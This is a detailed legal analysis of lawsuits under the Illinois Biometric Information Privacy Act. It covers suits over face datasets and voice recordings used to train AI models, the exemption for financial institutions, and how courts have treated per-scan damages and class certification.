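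The plaintiffs suing Amazon emphasised Rekognition, a service that lets customers match faces. Judge Robart accepted that the biometric data could be so built into the product that marketing it amounted to "commercially disseminating" the data, as Biometric Update's *Amazon told to stay put in court, Microsoft might escape BIPA case* also reports. He relied on an earlier case against Motorola Solutions, whose product searched a database of mugshots.

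Yew and Xiang doubt that the two outcomes fit the technology. Motorola had probably enrolled the plaintiffs, so its customers searched the plaintiffs' face data every time they used the product. Amazon, if it used the IBM data at all, probably only trained a network on it, which is also what the plaintiffs said Microsoft did.

Yew and Xiang want the law to count what the data contribute during development. They argue that face recognition owes most of its ability to training data, so a clause that covers only biometric data in the finished product misses most of the value. They also see Microsoft's and Amazon's ability to get the dataset from IBM as a sign of the market that Judge Robart thought the clause was meant to prevent.

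The first part of this argument is right about the engineering. The second part is weaker on these facts, because IBM charged nothing and prohibited commercial use. Yew and Xiang also do not address the lack of a consent exception in section 15(c). If improving a product with someone's face data counted as "profiting" from the data, a company that paid volunteers, told them everything and got signed releases would still break the law by selling the resulting software. Illinois can hardly have intended to make consent useless when the rest of the act is built around it. The argument therefore seems stronger as a case for amending the clause, perhaps to let people license their data for training, than as a criticism of Judge Robart's reading.

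Judges have also ruled the other way. In the Google suit, Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the federal court in San Jose first declined to interpret "otherwise profit from" because the complaint included so little about what Google had done with the data. Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data* reports that she dismissed the profit claim in December 2024. The Amazon ruling remains the most favourable for people who want to apply section 15(c) to training, but it concerned only what the plaintiffs had alleged.

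### Whether it happened in Illinois

Illinois courts presume that a state statute does not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly said so, and BIPA contains no such statement. A plaintiff must therefore show that the events behind the claim took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. On 17 October 2022 Judge Robart granted summary judgment to Microsoft and Amazon because Vance and Janecyk could not show this.

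The evidence about Microsoft concerned two people. Benjamin Skrainka, a contractor in Washington State, needed photographs to benchmark a face recognition product that Microsoft was considering acquiring. He downloaded the dataset in February 2019, looked at some of the pictures, and rejected them because they were low in quality and unlike passport photographs. Samira Samadi, a graduate student interning at Microsoft Research in New York, wanted to study how people judge whether two faces match. She needed several pictures of each person, spent about half an hour on the dataset, and used something else after seeing that it didn't have them. Both said they had not been interested in IBM's annotations.

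The plaintiffs' best evidence of a connection with Illinois was where the data might have been stored. Microsoft at first answered that its cloud would have split a copy into encrypted fragments and kept them in data centres likely to be in San Antonio and Chicago. It later said that Skrainka's copy would have gone to Washington or California, but Samadi's might still have reached Chicago if she had saved it to her online account. Judge Robart still called any connection with Illinois "too attenuated", because section 15(b) regulates how a company acquires data and does not address where the company stores them afterwards.

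Amazon's researchers downloaded the dataset in Washington and Georgia and, according to GeekWire's *Amazon and Microsoft deny using Flickr pics for facial recognition*, uploaded it to Amazon's cloud in Oregon. Both companies also defeated the claim of unjust enrichment, which requires a defendant to have kept a benefit unfairly, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that either had used the measurements.

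Neither company trained a model on the dataset, so the rulings do not directly settle what happens when a developer does. But their reasoning favours developers, because the courts based their decisions on where people downloaded, reviewed and evaluated the data. If a developer's engineers in California download a file of face measurements from a supplier in New York and train on it in Virginia, nothing the developer does takes place in Illinois, even if everyone whose face was measured lives in Chicago.

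A long supply chain also helps defendants. The judge distinguished earlier BIPA cases, including those against Google Photos, Shutterfly and Clearview AI, because those companies had allegedly collected the pictures or scanned the faces themselves. Flickr is in California, IBM did its work in New York, and only the plaintiffs' own uploading happened in Illinois. The October 2022 rulings would be less useful to a developer that scrapes photographs and scans them itself, though it could still cite the location of the scanning in its defense.

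The storage point is narrow because, by October 2022, section 15(b) was the only part of BIPA left in the Microsoft case. The act's other duties apply to companies "in possession" of biometric data, and a plaintiff could argue that possession happens where the servers are. Running a training job in Chicago that scans faces also differs from storing encrypted fragments there, because making the scan is arguably the act that requires a release. Developers can avoid this problem by using a data centre in another state.

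Illinois could add a sentence to BIPA extending it to residents' data wherever a company handles the data. Microsoft had a constitutional argument against such an extension, based on the limits on a state's power over interstate commerce, but Judge Robart did not decide it.

### The suit against Google

The case against Google was on hold while the IBM suit went on. Its course shows how much depends on what a plaintiff can find out before the evidence-gathering stage. Judge Freeman dismissed the complaint in March 2024, with permission to amend. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024) records the plaintiffs' argument that Google's failure to notify them took place in Illinois, where they lived. Freeman reasoned that Google had never interacted with them directly, so they had not shown that it owed them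 notice. That reasoning fits poorly with *Zellmer*, which the Ninth Circuit decided three months later.

Oberly, in *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons*, noted that only one BIPA suit had previously failed on extraterritoriality grounds so early, because judges usually want to see evidence first. Oberly, who advises companies, recommended the defence particularly to suppliers of biometric technology with no direct connection to Illinois.

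The amended complaint alleged a connection to Illinois. According to the plaintiffs, Google employed about 1,200 people in Chicago in 2019, engineered the Pixel phone there, and wanted diverse faces to improve the phone's face unlock (MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over Alleged Faceprint Database*). Google's lawyer told the judge that it defied common sense to place all this in Chicago instead of California. Judge Freeman replied that she could not read the facts in Google's favour at that stage, but warned the plaintiffs that their case was over if nothing important had happened to the dataset in Illinois (Courthouse News' *After setbacks, Google privacy suit moves forward*). In December 2024 she let the consent claim proceed. She also allowed the plaintiffs to keep seeking an injunction, but not the return of any profits.

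Nobody found out whether Google's engineers had used the data, or where. The parties settled in October 2025 on terms that MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) calls unspecified.

### Users have a stronger claim than strangers

The main authority on the other side is *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit thought it reasonable to infer that the legislature meant BIPA to protect people in Illinois even if some of the relevant activity happened elsewhere. Vance and Janecyk relied on *Patel* against Microsoft and Amazon. Judge Robart answered that Facebook had reached into Illinois by providing its service to the plaintiffs, and that their dealings with Facebook had led to the face scans.

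Amazon defeated Vance and Janecyk, who had not given it their photographs. But Maatman and Zmick report in *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* that in December 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld certification of a class of hundreds of thousands of people who had used Amazon's "virtual try-on" tool.

Users face a different obstacle in the terms of service. Large technology companies commonly choose California law there, and California gives individuals no general right to sue over biometric data, so a BIPA claim fails if the clause is enforced. Judge James Donato refused to apply California law in the Facebook litigation in 2016, and Judge Rosenstengel did the same in February 2026 in a suit over face filters in Meta's Messenger apps. According to Swift (2026), in *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks*, she found that California had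 an interest in regulating companies based there, but that Illinois had a materially greater interest in protecting its residents, and that applying California law would have gutted the Illinois act. The plaintiffs had sometimes used the apps outside Illinois, but this did not change her decision.

Under these rulings, a company with a chatbot or photo app takes a legal risk when it scans the faces of its Illinois users, wherever its servers are. If it trains on those scans, the territorial defence that worked for Microsoft will probably fail, because the company collected the data from people in Illinois through its own product. People whose faces are in a bought or downloaded dataset are in a weaker legal position than those users, even though they have signed no contract choosing California law.

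### The OkCupid photographs

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the AI company Clarifai, emailed a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data" for him. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photographs, with location and other information, and put no contractual limits on their use. Clarifai trained face recognition models on the photographs. This arrangement is closer to the market that Yew and Xiang worry about than IBM's free dataset was, because OkCupid's founders stood to gain if Clarifai did well. Section 15(c) would still be hard to apply because OkCupid handed over photographs, which BIPA excludes.

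An OkCupid user in Illinois sued Clarifai under BIPA, but a federal judge there dismissed the suit in 2021 for lack of personal jurisdiction because the plaintiff had not shown that Clarifai directed its business at Illinois. Personal jurisdiction concerns whether a court in Illinois has power over the defendant, while extraterritoriality concerns how far the statute reaches, though both depend on a company's ties to the state. The dismissal did not decide whether Clarifai had violated BIPA. A plaintiff can in principle sue again where the company is based, but the company could still raise extraterritoriality as a defence.

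The FTC began investigating after a *New York Times* article in 2019 and announced a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match on 30 March 2026. Its case relied on a claim of deception, so it did not need a biometric statute or a connection to any particular state. OkCupid's privacy policy had promised not to share personal information except in listed circumstances, and sharing it with Clarifai fitted none of them. The FTC also alleged that the companies concealed the transfer for years and tried to obstruct its investigation.

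The settlement imposes little on OkCupid and Match, which agreed not to misrepresent their privacy practices in future. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out that, unlike many earlier FTC privacy orders, the settlement requires no compliance programme and no notice to the people affected. The FTC had no authority to fine the companies for these violations. It did not accuse Clarifai of anything, and a deception case against Clarifai would have been hard to build because it had made no promise to OkCupid's users.

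Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs, and nine days later told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on them. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been and how long they had been in use (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026).

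## Suits over voices and images used to train generative AI

Seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine proposed class actions in Chicago's federal court between 11 and 13 May 2026. They sued Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung, alleging that each company had trained speech models on their recorded voices without the written release that BIPA requires. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin and Phil Rogers, retired television reporters who are famous in Chicago, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. Meisel (2026) reports in *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* that lawyers had until then mostly used BIPA to sue employers over fingerprint time clocks.

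The suits over Diversity in Faces relied on measurements that IBM had made before anyone trained on the pictures. The voice plaintiffs can point only to plain recordings, so they have to argue that a developer makes biometric data during training.

Musicians had made that argument a few months earlier. In October 2025, David Woulard and others sued Suno and Uncharted Labs, the maker of Udio. Both companies sell software that composes and performs songs from written requests. Members of the same group later sued Google, over its music model Lyria, and the Chinese company Kunlun Tech. In August 2026, Jason Isbell, David Lowery and two other musicians sued Suno separately in Boston under BIPA and several states' right-of-publicity laws.

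No court seems to have ruled yet on whether training a generative model collects anyone's voiceprint. In the Boston case, 16 more artists, including the Chicks, joined on 24 November, and the next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) describes the denial as keeping the case alive. The denial was probably a formality, because the plaintiffs had just replaced the complaint that the motion challenged, and Suno can file a new motion.

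Udio raised a more basic objection in April. According to Law360's *Woulard et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*, it argued that running a website accessible in Illinois does not give an Illinois court authority over how Udio developed its technology. Clarifai won on similar grounds. The plaintiffs suing ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, tried to prevent this defence by citing the company's paying subscribers in Illinois and a server near Chicago.

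### What a speech model computes about a voice

The journalists suing Meta allege that it took in hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, extracted the speakers' voiceprints, and now holds them "encoded in the parameters" of its audio models (Loevy & Loevy, *Complaint*, 2026). The musicians suing Google over Lyria allege that it "could not have built" the model's singing voices without computing representations of human voices, as quoted in Google's motion to dismiss (Google, 2026).

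The way speech models are trained partly supports these suits. Suppose two people in the training data read the same sentence, one at an average pitch of 110 hertz and the other at 210. A model given only the text and trained to minimise squared error will predict 160, which is neither person's pitch. That prediction is off by 50 for each recording, an average squared error of 2,500, whereas predicting 110 would give an average of 5,000. To get below 2,500, the model needs some information about who is speaking. Newer models avoid this averaging by drawing a sample, but they still have to keep the same voice throughout a sentence.

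So numbers that describe the voice must exist at some point in training. Where they arise depends on the design, and the BIPA claim is much stronger against some designs than others.

In older systems for many speakers, engineers number the speakers and give each a row in a table of vectors, which training adjusts along with the other weights. The finished model contains a separate description of each speaker in the training set. If the engineers kept the list that matches numbers to names, the table is very close to a set of templates.

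A system with a separate speaker encoder lets the developer keep less data about each speaker. The encoder computes an embedding for each training clip, the rest of the model learns to speak in the voice that the embedding describes, and the developer can then delete the embedding. But the developer has still run something like speaker recognition on every recording, and section 15(b) applies to collection. In *Zellmer*, the Ninth Circuit left open whether creating such data and deleting them almost immediately counts as collection.

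Meta's Voicebox, one of the models in the suit, works differently. Meta trained it to fill in a hidden stretch of each recording, using the transcript and the sound on either side. It can do this well only by continuing in the same voice, so its activations must carry information about the speaker. But that information is mixed with traces of the room's echo and the speaker's mood, no component is dedicated to describing the speaker, and the activations disappear when the next clip arrives. The plaintiffs point out that Voicebox can imitate someone from a two-second sample. Its training makes this possible, because the sample takes the place of the sound beside the hidden stretch.

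The musicians describe Lyria's training similarly. They say Google cuts a recording into small units of code called tokens, trains a model to predict the next tokens, and then teaches it to connect patterns of tokens with written descriptions of the music. One description mentions a male voice singing the main melody "in an emotional mood".

The clearest voiceprints may come from preparing the audio, before any model is trained. Podcasts and news broadcasts have several speakers, and a developer who wants one voice per clip commonly runs software that cuts the audio into short pieces, computes a speaker embedding for each piece, and groups the pieces whose embeddings are close. Speaker recognition relies on the same computation but also attaches names. A company that did this to Marin's broadcasts computed embeddings of her voice, whatever kind of model it later trained. The plaintiffs will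 probably not learn whether any defendant did so unless a case reaches the evidence stage.

*Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), a map from the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, includes three suits against Fireflies.AI. These belong closer to this end of the range because Fireflies sells an AI note-taker for meetings, which has to tell voices apart to record who said what.

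### Proving that a recording was used

Google and Meta asked judges in Chicago at the end of July to dismiss the journalists' suits. Both argued that the plaintiffs allege no facts showing that any of their recordings were used in training, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors’ AI training suits* (2026). The plaintiffs had pleaded this "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but cannot yet show it. They say they have no choice because the companies have never disclosed where their training audio came from.

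Steven Vance could count his 61 photographs in IBM's dataset because IBM had given the dataset to outsiders. Nobody outside Google can search Lyria's training set, and Google argues that the musicians suing over Lyria think their songs are in it only because the songs were on YouTube. Federal judges often accept allegations made on information and belief when the opposing party has the facts, but they still want some reason to think the allegations are true.

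A prolific speaker can have fairly good reason to think her voice is in the training data. If a developer took a random 1% of all audiobooks, the chance of missing all 200 of Dorcus's would be 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%, so the chance of including her voice would be about 87%. The true share could be far higher or zero, and developers don't sample at random, but the calculation shows why the lawyers chose people with decades of published recordings. Meta's researchers have also written that they trained Voicebox on audiobooks, though they didn't name titles. This disclosure helps Dorcus more than it helps a television reporter.

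The same arithmetic is a problem for the class, because a person with one recording would have a 1% chance of being in that training set. The lawyers therefore cannot establish who belongs to the class without the developer's records. They have asked the court to order Meta and ElevenLabs to identify the sources of their training audio, which would supply that proof, but they would get it only after winning the case.

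A model's output may also help prove whose voice it was trained on. In August 2024 two voice actors sued ElevenLabs in Delaware, alleging that it had built two of its standard voices, "Bella" and "Adam", from their audiobook narrations. The parties settled on confidential terms a year later. In Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) against ElevenLabs, the journalists cite that suit as notice that the company ignored. They lack equivalent evidence if, as Google argues in its case, nobody has identified an AI voice that the public would recognise as theirs.

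Getting Marin's voice back from a two-second sample would be weak evidence that Voicebox was trained on it, because Voicebox can also imitate people who were never in its training data. A voice that appears when the user supplies only a name is better evidence. The musicians suing Suno tried this with its newest model, v6, and got trombone salsa for "Willie Colón", with the name in the lyrics. But this shows that the model connects the name with a style of music, which it could have learned from recordings labelled by genre. Suno says its current models turn artists' names into general descriptions of musical characteristics.

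### Whether the data could identify the speaker

Meisel reports that industry experts expect the voice suits to depend on whether the data can identify people. In the only notable earlier voiceprint settlement, Whole Foods paid $300,000 in 2023 to 330 warehouse workers who alleged that the company used their voices to verify their identities. That alleged use left no room to argue that the data did not identify people.

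BIPA does not define "voiceprint", so Google used a legal dictionary and a 2017 opinion of the Illinois attorney general to argue that a voiceprint must record the features that distinguish one person's voice and must be usable to identify that person. It then relied on the musicians' own description of Lyria's training. They had alleged that Google first removed the artists' names and turned the recordings into tokens, but they named no step that isolated a voice.

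Google's best precedent is *Martell v. X Corp.*, partly because Judge Sunil Harjani, who decided it in 2024, is also hearing the Lyria case. The plaintiff argued that PhotoDNA, a tool that computes a code for each uploaded picture to recognise known images, had to scan any face in the picture to make the code. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024) reports that the judge found the plaintiff had not backed this claim with facts and dismissed the case. He also accepted X's argument that the code could not identify the plaintiff.

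The analogy to PhotoDNA is weaker than it looks, because PhotoDNA works equally well on a picture of a chair and doesn't need to analyze faces. A model that sings has to represent voices, for roughly the reason the pitch example shows. *Martell* still fits the musicians' pleading, because they too inferred a scan from what the product can do, and they could have described the steps in more detail.

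Google also points to Magenta RealTime, a related music model whose 800 million parameters it has published. Google argues that anyone can inspect the model and that the musicians have not found a single voiceprint in it. But reading the parameters would not reveal one, because such a network does not store information about voices in a labelled place. A researcher would have to run recordings of known singers through the model and check whether its internal activations distinguish one singer from another. The musicians could have tried this and apparently did not. Even a negative result would be weak evidence about Lyria, since a related model may have different training data and may not sing as well.

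The musicians' most awkward document for Google is the privacy notice of ProducerAI, its web-based music service, which warns users that the models "may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". Google replies that this concerns recordings that users upload, not the training data. That is a fair reading, and it follows the distinction between enrolling a person and training a model. ElevenLabs's privacy policy similarly acknowledges that the law may treat its customers' voice data as biometric. These notices make it harder for a company to argue that voice software of this kind never computes a voiceprint, but they don't establish that it computed one for each training clip.

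The *Delgado* test, which depends on what a company could do with its recordings, helps the journalists more than the musicians. Broadcasters and narrators publish under their own names, and the journalists allege that ElevenLabs took their recordings from pages that showed those names. A developer that kept the web address of each clip could easily match a voice to a person. If it discarded both the addresses and the names, as the musicians allege Google did with artists' details, its position is closer to Facebook's in *Zellmer*.

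### Licences, terms of service and written releases

Google first argues that the musicians gave it permission. Everyone who uploads to YouTube accepts terms that grant the service and its affiliates, including Google, a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use the upload and make derivative works from it. Google makes the same argument about licensed YouTube content against the journalists.

This defence largely fails against the BIPA claim, because Google concedes in a footnote that the claim falls outside the licence, since the act requires a separate and specific written release. The journalists are in a stronger position still. A television station or publisher often uploads a reporter's or narrator's work, in which case the speaker has not accepted YouTube's terms. BIPA requires a release signed by the speaker or the speaker's authorised representative, and a publisher's licence does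 not meet that requirement unless the contract says so. The Suno plaintiffs similarly argue that a record label's licence covers the recording but not the artist's identity. Suno says it built v6 entirely on licensed music.

Suits over Meta's voice features show how much the form of consent matters. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by a Californian who alleged that Messenger secretly captured his voiceprint. He had agreed when he signed up to let Meta use his data, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. Natalie Delgado's BIPA claim over the same service has survived Meta's motion for summary judgment.

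The two plaintiffs relied on different kinds of law. The Californian sued under an anti-hacking law, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Such a claim is hard to sustain once the user has given permission. A general clause about personal data can count as permission under an anti-hacking law and still fall well short of the written notice and release that BIPA requires.

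Even a fairly open disclosure may not satisfy Illinois law. When customers set up Voice ID, Amazon told them that its assistant Alexa would learn their voices and recognise them when they spoke. An Illinois court held that this might not be enough, because Amazon had not specifically said it was capturing a voiceprint. The judge called it "a close call", according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*. It is hard to see what a Voice ID user would have misunderstood, so in cases like this the Illinois rule seems to be more of a formality than a protection for users.

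The rule does affect what companies offer. Meta does not provide its AI translation of Reels, which re-voices a short video in another language while keeping the sound of the speaker, in Illinois or Texas. The journalists argue that this proves Meta knows the law, and they add that Meta signed contracts with Judi Dench, John Cena and other celebrities to use their voices. ElevenLabs likewise asks celebrities or their estates for approval before it sells their voices. But signing five celebrities is much easier than signing the millions of speakers who, according to the complaint, are in Meta's training data. The contracts therefore show that Meta knew how to get consent, but not that it could have done so at that scale. The plaintiffs respond that the law requires consent even when it is hard to get, and that Meta chose speed instead.

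A company could practically obtain releases by training only on its own users' data and asking them to sign on screen, because electronic signatures have been valid for releases since 2024. It would still lack releases from other people who speak in users' videos.

### Why plaintiffs prefer BIPA to copyright

Most of the prominent suits over generative AI have relied on copyright, which is the more obvious law for a musician whose song went into a training set. But copyright has a fair use defence, which lets a court excuse unlicensed copying after weighing its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco accepted that defence for language models trained on books, at least on the evidence before them. BIPA has no such defence. ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* reports that Matthew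 Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that biometric claims are novel and could let plaintiffs avoid fair use altogether.

Dorcus and Rogers may have no copyright claim, because the publisher or broadcaster usually holds the copyright in an audiobook or news report. Under BIPA, the claim belongs to the person who spoke. Google also wants the court to dismiss the copyright claims of several musicians because they had not registered their works before suing, but BIPA has no registration requirement.

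This route exposes plaintiffs to a defence called preemption. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) suits v. AI companies* (2026) predicts that the issue will come up in the four listed suits that also plead copyright. Google has already raised it. Google argues that its YouTube licence, though not a release under Illinois law, still defeats the BIPA claim, because enforcing BIPA would take back a right that the musicians had granted under federal law.

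Google cites suits by baseball players over broadcasts of their games and by a singer over a sample of her recording. In both cases the plaintiffs objected to the use of the recording itself. Computing a description of a singer's voice differs from copying, adapting or performing the song, and could be done just as well with a recording that nobody owned. If the musicians can show that Google computed such descriptions of their voices, its preemption defense should probably fail.

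The plaintiffs' own theory makes copyright preemption harder to avoid. The more they argue that training on a recording itself extracts a voiceprint, the more their BIPA claim looks like a complaint about copying the recording. They need to identify a step separate from the copying, and they cannot yet do so. Leaving out a copyright claim, as the journalists did, doesn't fully solve the problem, because the court compares the rights at stake, not the labels in the complaint. It does help that many of the plaintiffs own no copyright they could be using the BIPA claim to enforce.

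### Face photographs and the exemption for banks

*P.M. v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in June 2023, was the first attempt to use BIPA against an image generator. Its many claims included one that OpenAI had collected face data from the pictures it used to train DALL-E. The plaintiffs dropped the suit within a few months, so the claim was never resolved. One obvious weakness of the claim was that BIPA excludes photographs. A network that learns to generate images from captioned pictures processes faces the same way as everything else in them, so the plaintiffs would have had to show a face scan somewhere in the process.

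More recent suits concern image editing in Google's Gemini and in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The alleged scan happens when somebody uploads a picture. If a user uploads a picture of a woman and asks to see her in a red coat, the software must carry over a good deal of information about her face to keep it recognisable. Whether this is a scan of face geometry is unsettled, as it is for chat models that read pictures. But the plaintiffs avoid two of the problems that the voice suits face, because they know which picture the company received, and the company received it through a service it offers in Illinois. Under *Zellmer*, the woman does not lose protection if she is not the user.

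*Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) describes a suit closer to the older BIPA cases. The plaintiffs allege that Meta extracted biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs for a face recognition system for its glasses. Because the purpose of such a system is to recognise faces, Meta could not easily argue that it had no reason to measure them. The plaintiffs are also Meta's users, and courts have been more willing to apply Illinois law to claims by users than to claims by strangers whose pictures were in a downloaded dataset.

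In what appears to be the same case, Meta has asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss the claims. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show their own photographs were used, and that BIPA does not apply to the company because it has a financial services subsidiary.

The second argument rests on the act's exemption for financial institutions that are subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law that requires them to protect customers' data. The exemption also covers "an affiliate of a financial institution", and a parent company is normally an affiliate of its subsidiary. The dispute is over whether the affiliate must itself be subject to the federal law. If only the subsidiary must be, the exemption covers all of Meta, including the parts that have nothing to do with payments.

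Judges have applied the exemption for financial institutions to some unlikely defendants. Biometric Update's *Pindrop exempted from biometric data privacy lawsuit* reports that a judge exempted Pindrop, a maker of voice recognition software, for its work authenticating customers of the insurer John Hancock. An earlier ruling exempted DePaul University. In the Pindrop case, Amazon's cloud business argued that it was also exempt as a service provider to John Hancock, but the judge disagreed because the act exempts financial institutions, not their suppliers. Meta, however, can point out that the act does mention affiliates.

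But Pindrop's exemption depended on its financial work, and Meta's alleged face scans have no connection with payments. Under Meta's reading, the largest defendants in the voice suits, Google, Amazon and Apple, could also claim the exemption because they own payment companies, and so could nearly any retailer that set up a small lending business. Illinois legislators wrote the exemption to spare banks from following two sets of privacy rules for the same data, and a judge who reads it that way will probably require Meta to show that the federal law governs the photographs.

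## What damages and settlements changed

Meta has good reason to fight over an exemption written for banks, because BIPA damages grow with the number of people a company scans. A company with millions of users in Illinois can owe billions of dollars even if no user lost money. The Texas law allows a much higher penalty per violation, but only the state attorney general can sue under it, and none did until 2022. By then, workers and customers had filed hundreds of suits in Illinois.

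### Suing without a loss

In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach bought her 14-year-old son Alexander a season pass to the Six Flags amusement park in Gurnee, north of Chicago. When he went there on a school trip, he had to scan his thumb to get the pass. He came home with no paperwork, and nobody had asked him or his mother to sign anything. Six Flags kept his thumbprint even though he never went back.

An appeals court held that a "technical violation" like this gave the family no right to sue. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). The justices noted that Illinois's consumer fraud law requires a person to have suffered actual damage to sue, while BIPA, like the state's AIDS confidentiality law, lets any "aggrieved" person sue. They added that no regulator enforces BIPA, so only private suits make companies obey it, and that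 compliance should cost companies little.

A federal judge dismissed *Rivera*, a suit against Google, for lack of harm, and the plaintiffs sued again in an Illinois state court. *Rosenbach* soon established that plaintiffs there did not have to show harm, and Google settled for $100 million.

The fixed damages in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* also spare plaintiffs from having to measure their losses. Hardly anyone could prove how much a stored thumbprint harmed them, and in most privacy suits the plaintiffs argue over losses that are close to zero or impossible to measure. But $1,000 would not pay a lawyer to sue Google. A class action makes the suit worthwhile because one set of lawyers can claim the fixed sum for everyone the company treated in the same way.

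A flat sum is also crude, because it ignores what the company does with the data. Yew and Xiang point out that the mugshot database in the Motorola case could include people arrested by mistake, and that courts have paid little attention to the extra harm of being easier for the police to find.

### Apple's Siri and White Castle's fingerprints

On 29 January 2026 Judge Michael Mullen of the Cook County Circuit Court certified a class of Illinois residents who had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, since September 2014. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick report in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* that more than 13 million Apple IDs had an Illinois billing address and a device that could run Siri. A former Apple director testified that 20% to 30% of owners turn Siri on, which implies 2.6 to 3.9 million people.

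| Siri users in Illinois | At $1,000 each (negligent) | At $5,000 each (intentional or reckless) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 million | $2.6 billion | $13 billion |
| 3.9 million | $3.9 billion | $19.5 billion |

Apple objected that people use Siri in different ways and that the software had changed over the years. Judge Mullen answered that Siri's speech recognition computes "feature vectors" from everything a user says to it, on every device, and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that these vectors can identify a speaker. If that is right, one trial can decide the question for everyone. In the Photos case, Young reports, Apple similarly argues that the answer depends on how each user labelled their albums. Apple lost on certification there too. Neither judge has ruled that Apple broke the law.

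The Siri figures assume one payment per person, which was not a safe assumption until 2024 because of a case against the hamburger chain White Castle. Latrina Cothron, a manager there, scanned her fingerprint to use the computer and read her pay stubs. The company introduced the scans soon after she joined in 2004 and, according to Cothron, did not ask for consent until 2018. White Castle argued that she had sued too late because any claim had arisen with the first scan after BIPA took effect in 2008.

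The Illinois Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023) that a new claim arises with every scan and with every transmission to another company. The majority reasoned that a scanner has to capture the finger each time to compare it with the stored print. Justice David Overstreet argued in dissent that White Castle obtained nothing on the later scans that it did not already have. He wrote that a person can tell someone their middle name any number of times but can disclose it to them only once. The majority described the scanner correctly, but the dissent seems to describe the harm better, since the thousandth scan of a worker's finger reveals almost nothing that the first did not.

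White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per worker, or some 360 violations each at $5,000 per violation. One payment per worker would total $9.5 million at $1,000 each, or $47.5 million at $5,000. The majority accepted that its reading of the act might have harsh results, but noted that damages are discretionary, that nothing in the act suggests an intent to destroy a business, and that the legislature could make its wishes clear. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, close to $1,000 per worker.

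Counting every scan would be even stranger for software that listens all day. Someone who speaks to Siri twice a day makes 730 requests a year. At $1,000 per request, 2.6 million such users would be owed about $1.9 trillion for one year.

### One recovery per person

The legislature acted on the court's suggestion when it amended the law in August 2024, but judges then disagreed over whether the new limit covered older suits. Baker McKenzie's *Federal court rules that amendments to Illinois BIPA statute apply retroactively* describes two November 2024 rulings, issued nine days apart by the federal court in Chicago. One judge applied the limit to a pending case, reasoning that the amendment clarified an ambiguous text, and another refused.

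In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay* that the amendment applies retroactively, which settled the question for federal courts. The ruling cut the possible award for one plaintiff, who had scanned about 1,500 times, from $7.5 million to $5,000, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. The law firm, which defends companies, stresses that the judges also read the amendment's phrase "at most, one recovery" to mean that $1,000 and $5,000 are ceilings, so a court could award less.

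In *Clay*, the Seventh Circuit predicted how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that no Illinois appeals court had decided the question when *Clay* came out. The firm adds that smaller claims may no longer qualify for federal court. A person who sues alone under state law generally needs more than $75,000 at stake, which a single BIPA recovery cannot reach. A class generally needs more than $5 million, or just over 1,000 people at the higher rate. So the ruling may push small suits into state courts, which don't have to follow it.

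The amendment leaves other openings for multiple recoveries. It treats collection and disclosure separately, and it limits damages for repeated disclosures only when they go to the same recipient, so a company that sends one fingerprint to three vendors may owe damages for each one. The limit also applies only to the "same method of collection". If a developer replaces its speaker encoder and runs the new one over its old recordings, a plaintiff could argue that this is a new method and a new identifier. A judge might well find that argument too clever, but it could come up often because developers update their models frequently.

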